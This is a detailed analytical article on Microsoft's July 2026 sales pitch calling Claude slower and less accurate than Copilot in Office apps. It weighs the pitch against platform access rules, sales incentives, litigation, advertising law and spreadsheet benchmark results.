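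Tal Liani, an analyst at Bank of America, gave Kahn a better defence of Microsoft. He thought the AI companies were unlikely to build everything Microsoft sells, and that a bundle could win even if its assistant was only good enough. A company that already pays for Microsoft's security and office software may not want another contract, even for a better product.

### Google sells a complete system too

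Parikh's description of rivals as sellers of parts fits Google poorly. Google trains the Gemini models, sells an office suite (with Docs, Sheets, Gmail and Meet), runs one of the largest cloud computing businesses, and sells security software. Like Microsoft, it offers other companies' models on its cloud, including Claude. Both companies have also invested in Anthropic, which competes with them in office software.

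Google's system is more complete than Microsoft's in that Google can use its own models, while Copilot still depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for its most capable ones. Suleyman told Kahn it would take Microsoft two to three years to catch up with the leading labs. Google's office and AI teams can add a new feature without negotiating with a supplier that sells a competing assistant.

A salesperson could still make an honest case against Google to a company that runs on Word and Excel, because moving years of documents and habits to another suite is expensive. Gemini can work with Microsoft's files to some extent. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* shows that Gemini Enterprise, a business version, can read documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. But when Microsoft tested the products in May 2026, Gemini had no add-in that could read an open Excel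 file, while Claude and ChatGPT each had one.

Anthropic and OpenAI can offer a better assistant to a company that keeps Microsoft's apps, while Google's best offer is a full alternative to Microsoft. A customer that accepts Google's offer exchanges one supplier's complete system for another's.

### Getting new abilities first

The companies that train models have sometimes been well ahead of Microsoft with new products. Claude Code, which could write entire programs from a description, came out in 2025 and, by Kahn's account, changed software development within six months. Claude Cowork did something similar for office tasks in January 2026, and Microsoft launched its counterpart, Copilot Cowork, in March. Karl Keirstead, the UBS analyst, told Kahn that expecting a company of Microsoft's size to change direction as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic was "probably too demanding".

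There are good reasons to expect such a lead. A lab knows what its next model can do months before customers see it, and can build the product and train the model together. When the product exposes a weakness in the model, the lab's engineers can also correct it, whereas Microsoft has to work around it or ask the supplier to fix it.

But the lead can be short. Microsoft closed the gap in about two months by paying to use Anthropic's own model and harness in Copilot Cowork. Many large companies take longer than that to approve new software. A company can also get ahead without training its own model. The startup Cursor overtook GitHub Copilot before Claude Code did, with a programming tool that relied heavily on other companies' models. Microsoft's size and organisation probably slowed it down, as did its lack of a leading model.

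Microsoft's warning about relying on one supplier also applies to Claude's add-ins, which run only on Claude models. The add-ins' users could be left with a weaker model if OpenAI or Google pulls ahead, as Copilot's customers were in early 2025, when Claude topped many rankings. Getting Anthropic's newest features first is worth most to customers who expect its models to stay among the best.

### Companies that use more than Microsoft

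The case for an assistant that works across suppliers is stronger when more of a company's work happens outside Microsoft's software. A sales team might keep its customer records in Salesforce, write proposals in Google Docs and receive the client's figures in Excel. Claude can now work in all three and carry information from one to the next. For that team, an assistant built mainly around Microsoft 365 would miss much of the context.

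Microsoft partly answers this case by selling connectors that bring outside data into Copilot. The remaining difference is mostly where the assistant can act. Claude can edit a Google document in place, while Microsoft builds Copilot into its own apps. That matters little to a firm that keeps nearly everything in Microsoft 365, and such a firm may find Copilot simpler to manage.

Connecting to many companies' apps also has drawbacks. Each connection adds a set of permissions for the IT department to check, and the number of connectors is little indication of how well any of them works. Several of those in the November launch were still in beta. Forlini also warned that the new tools could use up tokens on material that nobody uses, a risk that applies to Copilot's agents too.

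### The access that Microsoft controls

An assistant that works across different suppliers' apps still needs each supplier's permission. Anthropic, for example, distributes its Office add-ins through Microsoft's app store, and a customer's IT staff install them from Microsoft's admin centre.

Claude also relies on Microsoft to find files and emails that an employee does not have open. The employee signs in with a Microsoft account, and Claude's connector receives a digital token that identifies them. When the employee asks a question, the connector uses the token to request data from Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other software reads data in Microsoft 365. Microsoft checks what the employee is allowed to see and returns the content for Claude to process. Anthropic says its connector fetches data only when a user asks for something and does not store copies of the files. Office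 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026), an independent test, also found that the connector gets its data through Graph.

Microsoft has made this access harder to get. Microsoft (2025) announced in June that, by default, administrators rather than employees would have to approve each outside app that reads employees' files and sites. The rule took effect that August, and Microsoft extended it to email and Teams by late November, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Microsoft was due to finish extending it to contacts and tasks by July 2026, the month of the sales meeting, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*.

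The rule puts rivals at a disadvantage, because an employee who wants to try Claude with work email may first have to persuade the IT department, whereas Copilot is Microsoft's own app. It is still a reasonable security measure, since a careless employee could otherwise give a malicious app access to confidential files. *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* gives security as Microsoft's reason. The rule covers all outside apps, and companies can set their own policy instead. Microsoft also announced it before adding Claude to Copilot, which makes it unlikely that Microsoft designed the rule to hold back Claude.

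Microsoft's paper on rival AI tools is more clearly part of the competition. In it, Microsoft advises customers to consider policies for other companies' add-ins and plugins, and recommends Copilot as the safer choice.

Under a May 2026 update to Microsoft's licensing terms, a company needs a Microsoft licence for every employee who benefits from an automated connection to Microsoft 365, even if only the agent signs in, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms May 2026*. A company therefore cannot save money by having one agent from Anthropic or OpenAI fetch documents for ten unlicensed employees. The update also forbids customers to use Microsoft's online services "to replicate product functionality". Microsoft does not define "replicate", but SAMexpert thinks the clause could cover a software firm that builds an assistant on Microsoft's cloud and sells it in competition with Copilot.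 The clause looks riskier for small firms that build on Azure than for Claude's add-ins, which Microsoft distributes in its own store.

An add-in can stop working inside another company's app even without a change of policy. On 24 November 2026, Claude disappeared from Excel, Word and PowerPoint for some people using personal Microsoft accounts, and the problem lasted almost a week, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026). Work accounts did not appear to be affected. Anthropic did not give a cause in its first notices, so the incident is not evidence that Microsoft interfered.

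A platform owner can also deliberately block a rival's agent. Amazon was blocking Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site in September 2026, Bishop reported. Microsoft has not blocked Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, all of which could read SharePoint files in its May test. It has reasons not to, because it owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, sells their models on Azure, and would anger customers who use their assistants in Office. But a company that keeps most of its documents in Microsoft 365 would still depend on Microsoft after choosing Claude, so it would be wise to check which permissions Claude needs before signing a long contract.

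## The critics' case: Microsoft is judging models that it also sells

In July 2026 The Next Web complained that Microsoft wanted its salespeople to call Claude "the weaker option" even though Copilot runs partly on Claude models. The critics' main objection is that Microsoft should not sell Claude inside Copilot if it is as poor as Andreou said, or disparage it if it is good enough to sell. The Next Web also doubted the value of the comparison, writing that companies that had chosen Claude for programming had seen the benchmarks and that a slide from a Microsoft salesperson with a quota to meet "is not the same evidence".

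The doubt about Microsoft's evidence is harder to answer than the charge of inconsistency. A company can contradict itself and still be right about a competitor, but nobody outside Microsoft can check its comparison because it has not published the tasks or results. The Next Web's evidence is also limited, because Claude's success in programming is weak evidence of how well it edits spreadsheets.

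Critics also attacked Microsoft for calling its own models better than its rivals', though it may never have claimed this. The Next Web wrote that the sales force would present the in-house models as both better and cheaper, and CXM wrote of Microsoft declaring its own models the strongest. No account quotes an executive saying so. Andreou compared Claude with Copilot, which still relied heavily on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Microsoft had already publicly conceded that its MAI models were behind the best.

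### Why Microsoft might sell Claude and still criticise it

Companies coach their salespeople against competitors all the time, and The Next Web itself saw "nothing improper" in the meeting. OpenAI's internal memo of April 2026 was harsher than anything reported from Microsoft's meeting. In it, Dresser complained about Microsoft and accused Anthropic of using accounting methods that made its revenue look bigger than it was, and of building its message on "fear" and "restriction", according to Axios. But OpenAI does not sell Anthropic's models, so the memo shows only that such attacks are common and doesn't help explain how a company can criticise its own supplier.

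Microsoft's earlier dealings with OpenAI are a closer precedent. For a time the two companies sold nearly identical access to OpenAI's models at the same price, and Microsoft's salespeople had to lure customers away from OpenAI "while touting its technology", according to The Information. This wasn't a contradiction, because they praised the model and competed on everything else. Andreou's comparison, at least as reporters retold it, included no such praise.

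Shops face a similar conflict when they sell their own brands beside other companies' products. A supermarket can recommend its own cereal as cheaper, and no one thinks it dishonest to stock the famous brand too. Nadella's Unilever example was a recommendation of this kind. But a shopper can see both boxes, whereas someone who leaves Copilot on Auto may not know which model produced the answer. CXM suggests that customers ask Microsoft's account team which models power the features they use, whether that has changed recently, and whether the contract entitles them to notice of the next change.

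The best reply to the critics is that Microsoft can criticize a rival's product without criticizing its model, but whether customers notice the difference depends on how carefully the salesperson words the criticism. A customer who is told only that Claude is inaccurate, and then finds Claude in Copilot's menu, will reasonably wonder why Microsoft put it there.

These replies deal with the charge of inconsistency, but they don't make the comparison more reliable. Its reliability depends partly on what Microsoft and its salespeople stood to gain.

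### What the quotas reward

Many large companies buy Microsoft's software through an Enterprise Agreement, a multi-year contract whose renewal is the salesperson's main chance to sell them something more expensive. Microsoft's FY27 quotas reward field sales staff for upgrading customers to Microsoft 365 E5, E7 and Copilot, according to *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Kelley, 2026), an article for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft. At list prices, moving a company with 10,000 employees from E5 to E7 would bring Microsoft about $4.7 million more a year. That upgrade is harder to sell to a customer who is content with E5 and wants to add Claude.

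Microsoft gives the companies that resell its software similar incentives. The consultants Zuman and Meekel write in *Microsoft FY27 incentives* that the new scheme rewards these partners more explicitly for AI adoption and customers' cloud use. They expect the same priorities to shape how Microsoft's account teams negotiate with customers. A customer may therefore hear much the same advice from Microsoft and from a reseller, whose agreement should not count as an independent opinion.

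Kelley describes quotas for products and bundles and doesn't mention any for models. A salesperson who sells a Copilot seat presumably gets the same credit whether it runs on Claude, GPT or MAI. The salesperson therefore gains by keeping customers from buying the Claude assistant, but has little personal reason to tell them which model would suit them best.

Microsoft's incentive to criticize these models doesn't make its criticisms false. Anthropic's salespeople have an incentive to praise Claude, and their claims about it deserve the same caution. But a seller's comparison counts as a measurement only if the seller also provides the test.

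### Pressure from investors

By the time of the sales meeting, Microsoft's shares had fallen about 20% since January 2026. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg's report, says investors worried that new AI tools would replace established software and that Microsoft was spending too much on data centres.

Microsoft put $41 billion into capital expenditure and leases in the quarter that ended in June, 69% more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). Revenue grew 18% over the same period. In April, Hood raised planned spending for calendar 2026 to $190 billion, about $37 billion more than analysts expected.

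Copilot competes with Azure customers for computing power. In January, Hood told investors that Azure would have grown faster if Microsoft had not given some of its chips to Copilot and AI research. Analysts at Melius Research called this a "no-win situation". They argued that if rival assistants improve, Microsoft has to spend more on Copilot to keep up, and so has less capacity left to sell through Azure. On that view, Microsoft badly needed strong Copilot sales to justify the chips Copilot was using.

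Microsoft's shares had their worst day after those January results, falling from $481.63 to $433.50. With roughly 7.4 billion shares, that is a loss of about $357 billion in market value, which matches the "$357bn drawdown" that The Next Web offers as a motive for the July pitch. The outlet saw the pitch as a way to argue that "the spending bought something".

That is plausible, but it is an inference. No account of the meeting describes an executive linking the criticism of Claude to the share price, and a company opening a new sales year would probably coach its staff against competitors even if its shares were rising. Microsoft's investors also had reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in the quarter before the meeting. Microsoft's earnings of $4.74 a share included a 27-cent boost, most of which came from the gain on its Anthropic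 stake. Without that boost, Microsoft would still have beaten analysts' forecast of $4.24. The shares rose 9% in after-hours trading on 29 July, when Microsoft published those results, but were still down 19% for the year.

### The shareholder suit

On 12 June, a month before the sales meeting, a Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft in a federal court in Seattle over what its executives had said about Copilot. City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) proposes a class action for everyone who bought Microsoft shares between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026. The defendants are Microsoft, Nadella, Hood, Spataro and Rajesh Jha, who ran the office products at the time, but not Parikh or Andreou.

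The fund alleges that the executives praised Copilot while they knew of serious problems with it, or recklessly ignored them. It says that the branding was confusing, products connected poorly with each other, computing power was short, and Microsoft's own flagship model ranked well below competitors in benchmark tests. It argues that investors lost money when the truth began to emerge in January. Microsoft disclosed for the first time that month that it had sold 15 million Copilot seats, when more than 450 million people used the commercial version of Microsoft 365.

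One of the statements the fund calls misleading closely resembles the July pitch. At a UBS conference in December 2025, an interviewer asked Jha about competition from Gemini. Jha said that rival assistants reached a company's information through connectors, which was like drinking "through a very thin straw", whereas Copilot already understood a user's projects, colleagues and customers. He said customers had compared the two approaches side by side and "the gap is very significant and growing". In the same answer he promised that Copilot would use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else that gave the best result. Criticising rival products while welcoming a rival's models is consistent. But Jha did not name the customers or give their results, so his comparison was as hard to check as Andreou's.

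Much of the fund's evidence comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported in February 2026 that problems with Copilot had frustrated users. The newspaper also described an email from about a year earlier in which Nadella complained to Jha that Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser could not help with a public web page. The email suggests that Nadella knew of at least some faults, but it does not show that Copilot was worse than its rivals overall or that he meant to mislead anyone.

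Microsoft's defenders can point out that Copilot has changed. In June 2026 Mat McBride, a finance executive at Microsoft, told an investor conference that the company had launched 625 new Copilot features over the past year and that the product was "way different than it was 90 days ago". If so, evidence about Copilot in 2025 is of little use in judging the version that Andreou compared with Claude, and a comparison from July 2026 will soon be out of date too.

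For now, the suit is weak evidence that Microsoft misled anyone. It is at an early stage. On 8 September 2026 the court chose South Korea's National Pension Service to lead the case for the investors, according to *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, the law firm that represents the pension service. That decision did not address whether the allegations are true. American courts often dismiss complaints about vague praise such as "best-in-class", a phrase Nadella used, because they do not expect investors to rely on it.

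### The 2025 review of Copilot advertising

There is better evidence in a decision by the National Advertising Division, a body through which the American advertising industry regulates itself. It opened an inquiry into Microsoft's website on its own initiative and looked at the evidence behind the claims. National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the decision that closed the case on 30 May 2025, was mixed:

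| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise large amounts of data and draft new content | Supported |
| Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data" | Microsoft should disclose the limits of Business Chat |
| 67%, 70% and 75% of users say they are more productive, depending on how long they have used it | Microsoft should drop the claim or explain its basis |
| Users complete everyday tasks 29% faster and write first drafts 43% faster | Microsoft withdrew the claim before a ruling |
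| Copilot returns 112% to 457% on its cost over three years | Microsoft withdrew the claim before a ruling |

The division largely sided with Microsoft on its claims about what Copilot could do. Microsoft's website did not mention next to those claims that Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000. But Microsoft's data showed that users rarely ran into limits on file size, and the division accepted that the limits made little difference in practice.

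The objection to "seamlessly" concerned Business Chat, a version of Copilot that could answer only in text. An employee who asked it for a presentation had to copy the answer into PowerPoint, while Copilot in PowerPoint could make the slides. Because Microsoft called both Copilot, the division thought customers might not notice the difference.

The productivity figures are more relevant to the July pitch. They came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work and rated their agreement with statements about its benefits. The division accepted that the survey measured how productive people felt, but not that it supported precise percentages that readers would take as facts about productivity. It also noted that people's expectations of AI might have influenced their answers.

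Microsoft disagreed with the division about the wording of its advertising but promised to follow the recommendations. The division did not find that Microsoft had deliberately misled customers, and it never judged the claims that Microsoft had withdrawn. So the decision is a reason to ask for Microsoft's data, not to disbelieve everything the company says about Copilot.

It also states that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for their claims, that test conditions should resemble ordinary use, and that precise claims need equally precise evidence. By this standard, Microsoft would need to have timed both products and counted their mistakes on typical office tasks before claiming that one was "slower and less accurate." It may have done so. Microsoft also told the division that selling Copilot to a business typically takes around nine months, which gives customers time to ask questions.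 The division replied that later explanations cannot correct a misleading advertisement, even when the buyers are IT professionals.

### Whether the law covers a sales conversation

The National Advertising Division deals with national advertising, not a salesperson's remarks in a meeting. Companies suing over a competitor's false claims in the United States mainly use section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. Congress extended it in 1988 to cover false statements about another company's goods as well as the speaker's own, as Beebe (2019) explains in a legal casebook. The law applies only to "commercial advertising or promotion".

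Courts generally use a four-part test to decide what that phrase covers, according to *Not Just for Consumers* (Miller, 2011). The statement must be commercial speech, come from a competitor, aim to influence buyers and reach enough of the relevant market. A Microsoft salesperson criticising Claude to a customer would easily meet every requirement except the last.

The leading case on that requirement, *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), resembles Microsoft's situation in that Fendi disparaged a shop that sold its own brand. The boutique, in New Jersey, sold Fendi goods until 1991. After Fendi opened its own shop in New York, the staff there told some customers that the boutique's goods were inferior or fake. The boutique sued, but it had a mailing list of more than 8,000 customers and could prove only about a dozen disparaging remarks, all made after the shopper had brought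 up the boutique. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Lanham Act claim. It said that remarks must be part of "an organized campaign to penetrate the relevant market", though sales presentations to buyers can qualify.

The Lanham Act usually doesn't cover a single sales pitch. In 2011 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over a company's statements to the US Army because the company had made them to only one potential buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Can Targeted Pitches Be False Advertising* (2011). But the Act does cover spoken statements by sales representatives if they are "sufficiently widespread", according to *Private Remedies for False or Misleading Advertising* in the American Bar Association's handbook, *Consumer Protection Law Developments*.

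Microsoft's coaching could therefore matter legally. The boutique never proved that Fendi told its staff to disparage it, and a former employee said nobody had explicitly told her of such a policy. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft executives gave a whole sales force the same arguments. If salespeople then raised them with a large share of Microsoft's customers, a court might well see an organised campaign. Anthropic would still have to prove that the statements were false or misleading. Parikh's slogan about "parts" is probably too vague for that, but a court could test a claim that Claude is slower. State law may also apply to remarks that reach only a few people. In the Fendi case, several claims of slander and disparagement under New York law went to trial after the Lanham Act claim failed.

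European law is stricter as written. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) defines advertising as a "representation in any form" that a business makes to promote its goods or services. The definition sets no minimum audience, so it could cover a remark to one customer, although national laws and courts decide how the rule works in each country. A comparison is lawful only if it is not misleading, does not discredit or denigrate the competitor, and objectively compares "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features" of products that meet the same need.

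Speed and accuracy in Excel are relevant features that a customer could verify. Microsoft would have more difficulty showing that the tasks were representative, since a seller can usually find some on which its own product wins. EU countries must also allow their courts to demand evidence from the advertiser at short notice, and to treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. Microsoft might therefore have to produce the test results behind Andreou's comparison, whereas in an American court Anthropic would normally have to prove the claim wrong.

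A lawsuit still looks unlikely. Anthropic would be suing a large customer that is also one of its shareholders, and it would need evidence of what salespeople told customers. The accounts of the July meeting cover only what executives told the salespeople.

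## Whether Claude is slower and less accurate than Copilot in Office

Public tests do not support Andreou's claim that Claude is less accurate than Copilot in Microsoft's office apps. Two tests from 2026 suggest the opposite, although one covered a single spreadsheet and a company that sells a competing tool reported the other. There is very little public evidence on speed. The answer also depends on what Andreou meant by "Claude".

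### What the claim could mean

The accounts of the meeting leave open whether Andreou was comparing models or products. A tester would check the two claims in different ways.

If Andreou meant the model, the tester would stay inside Copilot and run the same workbook task with Claude and then with a GPT model, timing each run and checking each answer. Because the rest of Copilot would be the same, any difference would come mainly from the model. The result would help Copilot customers choose a model, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to buy Copilot instead of Claude.

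If Andreou meant the product, the tester would compare Anthropic's add-in with Copilot, probably with Copilot left on Auto. This comparison is more useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show which part of the product made the difference. The two products might be running the same model, since Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* says that Claude also powers Agent Mode in Excel for Copilot customers. If Andreou's Copilot was using Claude that day, the gap came from the software that each company had built around it.

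### How one model can give different results in two products

A model cannot open a workbook by itself, so the product sends it the user's request, some instructions and part of the file. The model replies by calling a tool, for example to read a range of cells or write a formula. The product carries out the call and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model finishes or the product stops it.

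The products can differ at each stage. Suppose an employee asks for a forecast that uses the prices a supplier emailed on Monday. A product that can't search the employee's mailbox will have to ask for the prices or guess them. Products also give the AI model different tools. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), a study that used cases from MBA teaching, reports that Microsoft's interface for add-ins limits what Claude can do with Data Tables, an Excel feature that recalculates a spreadsheet model for many different inputs. Claude gets around the limit by compressing the spreadsheet model into one or more cells. Some products also let the AI model work longer before they stop it.

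Copilot Cowork is a good example because it launched with the same Claude model and harness as Claude Cowork. Kahn says a typical job for it is preparing for a customer meeting by assembling a presentation, pulling together the financial figures, emailing the team and scheduling time to prepare. Much of the information for that job is in the company's calendar and email, which Copilot Cowork could reach through Work IQ. Claude Cowork was better suited to jobs that depended on files saved only on a laptop, because Copilot Cowork did not work locally, which Spataro called "a feature, not a bug".

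The winner would therefore have depended on the choice of tasks, even though both products ran the same model. Copilot Cowork could have beaten Claude Cowork on tasks that used company email and lost to it on tasks that used local files.

In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets, and ran several of the models in more than one product. The share of spreadsheets that passed varied a lot between products. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had very different pass rates in Claude Code and Claude for Excel, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

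The numbers in the spreadsheets were about equally accurate whichever commercial product the model ran in, and the difference was mostly in how polished the work was. In Claude for Excel, Fable 5.1 got nearly as many answers right as it did elsewhere, but it explained fewer of its formulas and used the wrong font colours more often. It also built more compact spreadsheets there. For one company valuation, it used Excel's built-in iteration, whereas in Claude Code and Claude Cowork it copied out dozens of rows. The add-in is therefore an unlikely cause if Andreou's "less accurate" meant wrong numbers, but it could well have made Claude look worse if he was counting everything a reviewer would have to fix.

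Speed also depends on the product. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same benchmark, found that Claude's web assistant running Opus 4.6 was among the fastest commercial products. When the researchers ran models in their own simple harness, Opus took the longest.

### What outsiders know of Microsoft's comparison

The accounts of Andreou's side-by-side comparison omit the tasks and the version of Claude, along with other details that affect the result. They don't state how many times Microsoft ran each task, who judged the answers, or whether the judges knew which product had produced them. They also leave out which model Copilot was using and whether "slower" referred to the first reply or to a finished file.

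Another gap is the effort setting, which in many models lets the user or the product choose how long the model reasons before it answers. In a June 2026 test by the consulting firm SEI (2026), moving the same model from low to high effort raised its score by 7 to 10 points. Poeltl and colleagues found a smaller effect on Fable 5.1, whose average score rose from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum. A tester could therefore make Claude look less accurate by running it on low effort, or slower by running it on high.

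It would be harder to make Claude look both slow and inaccurate this way, because extra time usually improves accuracy. If Andreou's result was real, the cause was more likely the software around Claude, such as a connector that was slow and retrieved the wrong file, or a choice of tasks that suited Copilot. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the tasks and the finished files.

### Tests that included both products

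SEI's test is the most useful for judging Andreou's claim, partly because SEI ran it only a month before the sales meeting. SEI asked 115 questions about one Excel file with more than 100,000 data points. The strongest Claude models, and the ChatGPT models that reason for longest, scored between 97% and 100%. It made little difference whether SEI used them directly or through Copilot, and at high effort Claude Opus did as well in Copilot as in Anthropic's own product. But Copilot on Auto scored only 81%.

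These results count against both versions of the claim. Claude was among the most accurate models available in Copilot, and Copilot's usual setting, Auto, was less accurate than Claude at high effort. Comparing Auto with Claude's default setting is fairer, because most people would leave both unchanged. Claude Sonnet at its default low effort scored 90%, nine points more than Auto. With 115 questions, chance could produce a gap of about that size, so this result is only suggestive. The 16-point gap between Auto and the 97% scores is too large to attribute to chance.

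More questions would not fix the test's other limits. All 115 were about a single file, and a product that reads that file well might do badly with another. SEI also asked only for answers about a spreadsheet, while much of the work in Excel involves building or changing one.

Ankura, another consulting firm, tested Excel assistants on work for finance departments. Shortcut, whose own assistant came first, reports that Claude for Excel ranked above Microsoft 365 Copilot and that ChatGPT's add-in came fifth. Claude trailed Shortcut by as much as it led Copilot. Shortcut's account deserves caution because its own product won, but it had no obvious reason to favour Claude over Copilot, as it competes with both. Ankura also found that none of the tools produced a financial model usable without meaningful human review.

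A speed test by GPT for Work, which sells its own Excel add-in, favors neither Copilot nor Claude. The company asked the tools to generate text for whole columns of a spreadsheet, in tests of 100 and 1,000 rows. Copilot filled the cells with ordinary formulas instead of generating text, and Claude reached its usage limits and finished neither test. The company chose a task its own product is built for, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. But it does show why a speed comparison has to account for whether the product finished the job, since Copilot may have responded quickly here and still left the user with all the work to do.

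### Spreadsheet benchmarks

Microsoft did give figures in an earlier comparison of Copilot with Claude in Excel. In autumn 2025 it reported how Copilot's new Agent Mode did on SpreadsheetBench, a set of tasks that researchers took from Excel forum questions. Graders check whether the right values end up in the right cells. A table that Shortcut (2025) published that October lists scores of 57.2% for Copilot and 42.9% for Claude with Opus 4.1. The benchmark's organisers had verified neither score.

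That 14-point gap is the best public precedent for what Andreou said, but it is out of date. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.1 several times, and the test has become so easy that it no longer separates the best products. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports a score far above anything in the 2025 table, which put the company second on the public leaderboard.

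GPT for Work also repeated tasks it had failed, which few companies do. It ran 11 of them ten times each, and seven succeeded in at least half of the new runs. Most of the failures had been slips, such as a missing dollar sign in a formula, rather than signs that the model couldn't do the task. But the company didn't repeat its successes, some of which would presumably have failed on a second attempt, so the true score may be no higher than the published one.

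The second, harder version of SpreadsheetBench uses whole business workbooks, in which agents build financial models, find errors and make charts. Claude Opus 4.6 led it in June 2026 with 34.89%. Claude used a general command-line tool instead of Anthropic's add-in, so the score is evidence about the model, not about the add-in that Andreou's salespeople compete with.

Claude models also took the top three places in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on building financial models. On 20 October 2026, Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 75.94% and Sonnet 5.5 with 75.71%. Fable averaged about half an hour per test. The three scores are too close to rank the models, but they make it hard to argue that Claude models are generally inaccurate in spreadsheets. Vals AI has since archived this version of the benchmark.

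MBABench-2.0, from October 2026, is the most demanding and most thoroughly documented of these tests. Finance experts wrote the tasks and estimated that the longest would take an experienced person 33 hours. Each agent received a workbook with instructions and data, and had to build the rest. To pass, an agent had to answer every question about the finished workbook correctly and break only a few of the rules for professional spreadsheets, such as keeping fixed numbers out of formulas.

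The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Fable 5.1 was narrowly the most accurate model in Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Even so, on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the best agent got all the numbers right only 59% of the time. One task required ten years of daily accounts for a company, followed by a valuation and 130 answers. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork got all 130 right, and it still failed the task, partly because its spreadsheet broke when someone changed the main inputs substantially.

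Most of the wrong numbers came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. The strongest agents rarely made mechanical spreadsheet mistakes, but they made about as many mistakes of understanding as the weaker ones. These are harder for a user to notice because the spreadsheet looks complete and tidy.

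An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded most of the rules. Human experts checked its work on 12 attempts and agreed with 96.4% of its verdicts. It missed real faults more often than it reported false ones, so the low pass rates are, if anything, too high. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the research, which is a reason to be careful with small differences in their favour, but even the top score was only 16%, which doesn't make either company look good.

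Poeltl and colleagues tested the Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI but not Copilot, so their benchmark cannot show whether Copilot would have beaten Claude. The results show that Claude's models are among the best at this work, and that even a good product can fail most of the time when the task is long enough.

Customers also need to know which Claude model they are judging. *Claude for Excel is Transformative* reports that results varied greatly between models, and that the cheaper ones made errors when building a spreadsheet from a written problem. In one case Claude changed a figure in the source data, which made the results technically wrong. A salesperson could therefore show a customer a real Claude mistake that the best Claude model would not have made.

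### Word, PowerPoint and Outlook

Good public tests of the two products outside Excel are hard to find. In 2025, The Decoder cited reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was better than OpenAI's models at making presentations, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced those models.

AI is easier to test in Excel than in Word because a cell is either right or wrong, whereas two good memos on the same subject may share hardly a sentence. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations, experts compare two pieces of work and say which they prefer. This method would suit documents and slides, although it takes a lot of experts' time. A test of email would also have to check whether the assistant found the right messages and whether it revealed anything the recipient should not see.

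Andreou's claim covered Microsoft's office apps in general. Even a careful test in Excel would not justify telling a law firm that Claude is worse at redlining contracts in Word.

### What has changed since July

Microsoft and Anthropic have both changed their products since the sales meeting. By early October, Copilot users could choose GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026). Anthropic had by then released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, which was its best public model in July. Microsoft also shifted Copilot's Agent Mode towards OpenAI's models and, in November, launched the office apps inside Copilot.

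*Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that at the start of December, Nadella acknowledged that AI models had not been good enough for Copilot to do really complex work in Excel. Companies had been paying for Copilot since November 2023. The remark shows that Microsoft can sell a product confidently for years despite serious weaknesses in Excel, but Nadella was talking about the past, so it doesn't show that Copilot was worse than Claude in July.

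A salesperson who still uses the July comparison is describing versions that customers can no longer buy. Andreou may have been right at the time and wrong by October, or the reverse.

### What a fair test would look like

In a fair test, testers would choose real tasks from several departments before seeing how either product did. They would give both products the same request and files, and access to the same email and documents. They would also record the model, the effort setting and the date. Poeltl and colleagues recorded the date of every attempt because many of these products don't display a version number.

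The testers would need to run two comparisons to cover both meanings of Andreou's claim. In one, they would leave each product on its default settings, as most employees do. In the other, they would select the same Claude model in both, so that any difference came from the products rather than the model. They would run each task several times, because the same product can give different results on the same task.

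People who know the work should grade the results without knowing which product made them. Removing the product's name may not be enough, because an experienced grader could learn to recognise differences in how the models build spreadsheets. In MBABench-2.0, for example, GPT-6 Astra never named important input cells, while Fable 5.1 often did. Using several graders who work for neither company would reduce the problem.

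A speed comparison should measure the time until someone has a result they can use. Suppose one product delivers a spreadsheet in 2 minutes and the employee spends 15 minutes correcting it, while another takes 10 minutes and needs 3 minutes of corrections. The first product would look 8 minutes faster in a sales demonstration that left out corrections, but the employee would finish 4 minutes later with it.

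Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel* followed part of this design. It gave Claude, Copilot and two other tools the same file and request in each of five scenarios, and scored speed, accuracy and appearance. This is a sensible way to try out the tools, but five scenarios are far too few to measure a difference in accuracy.

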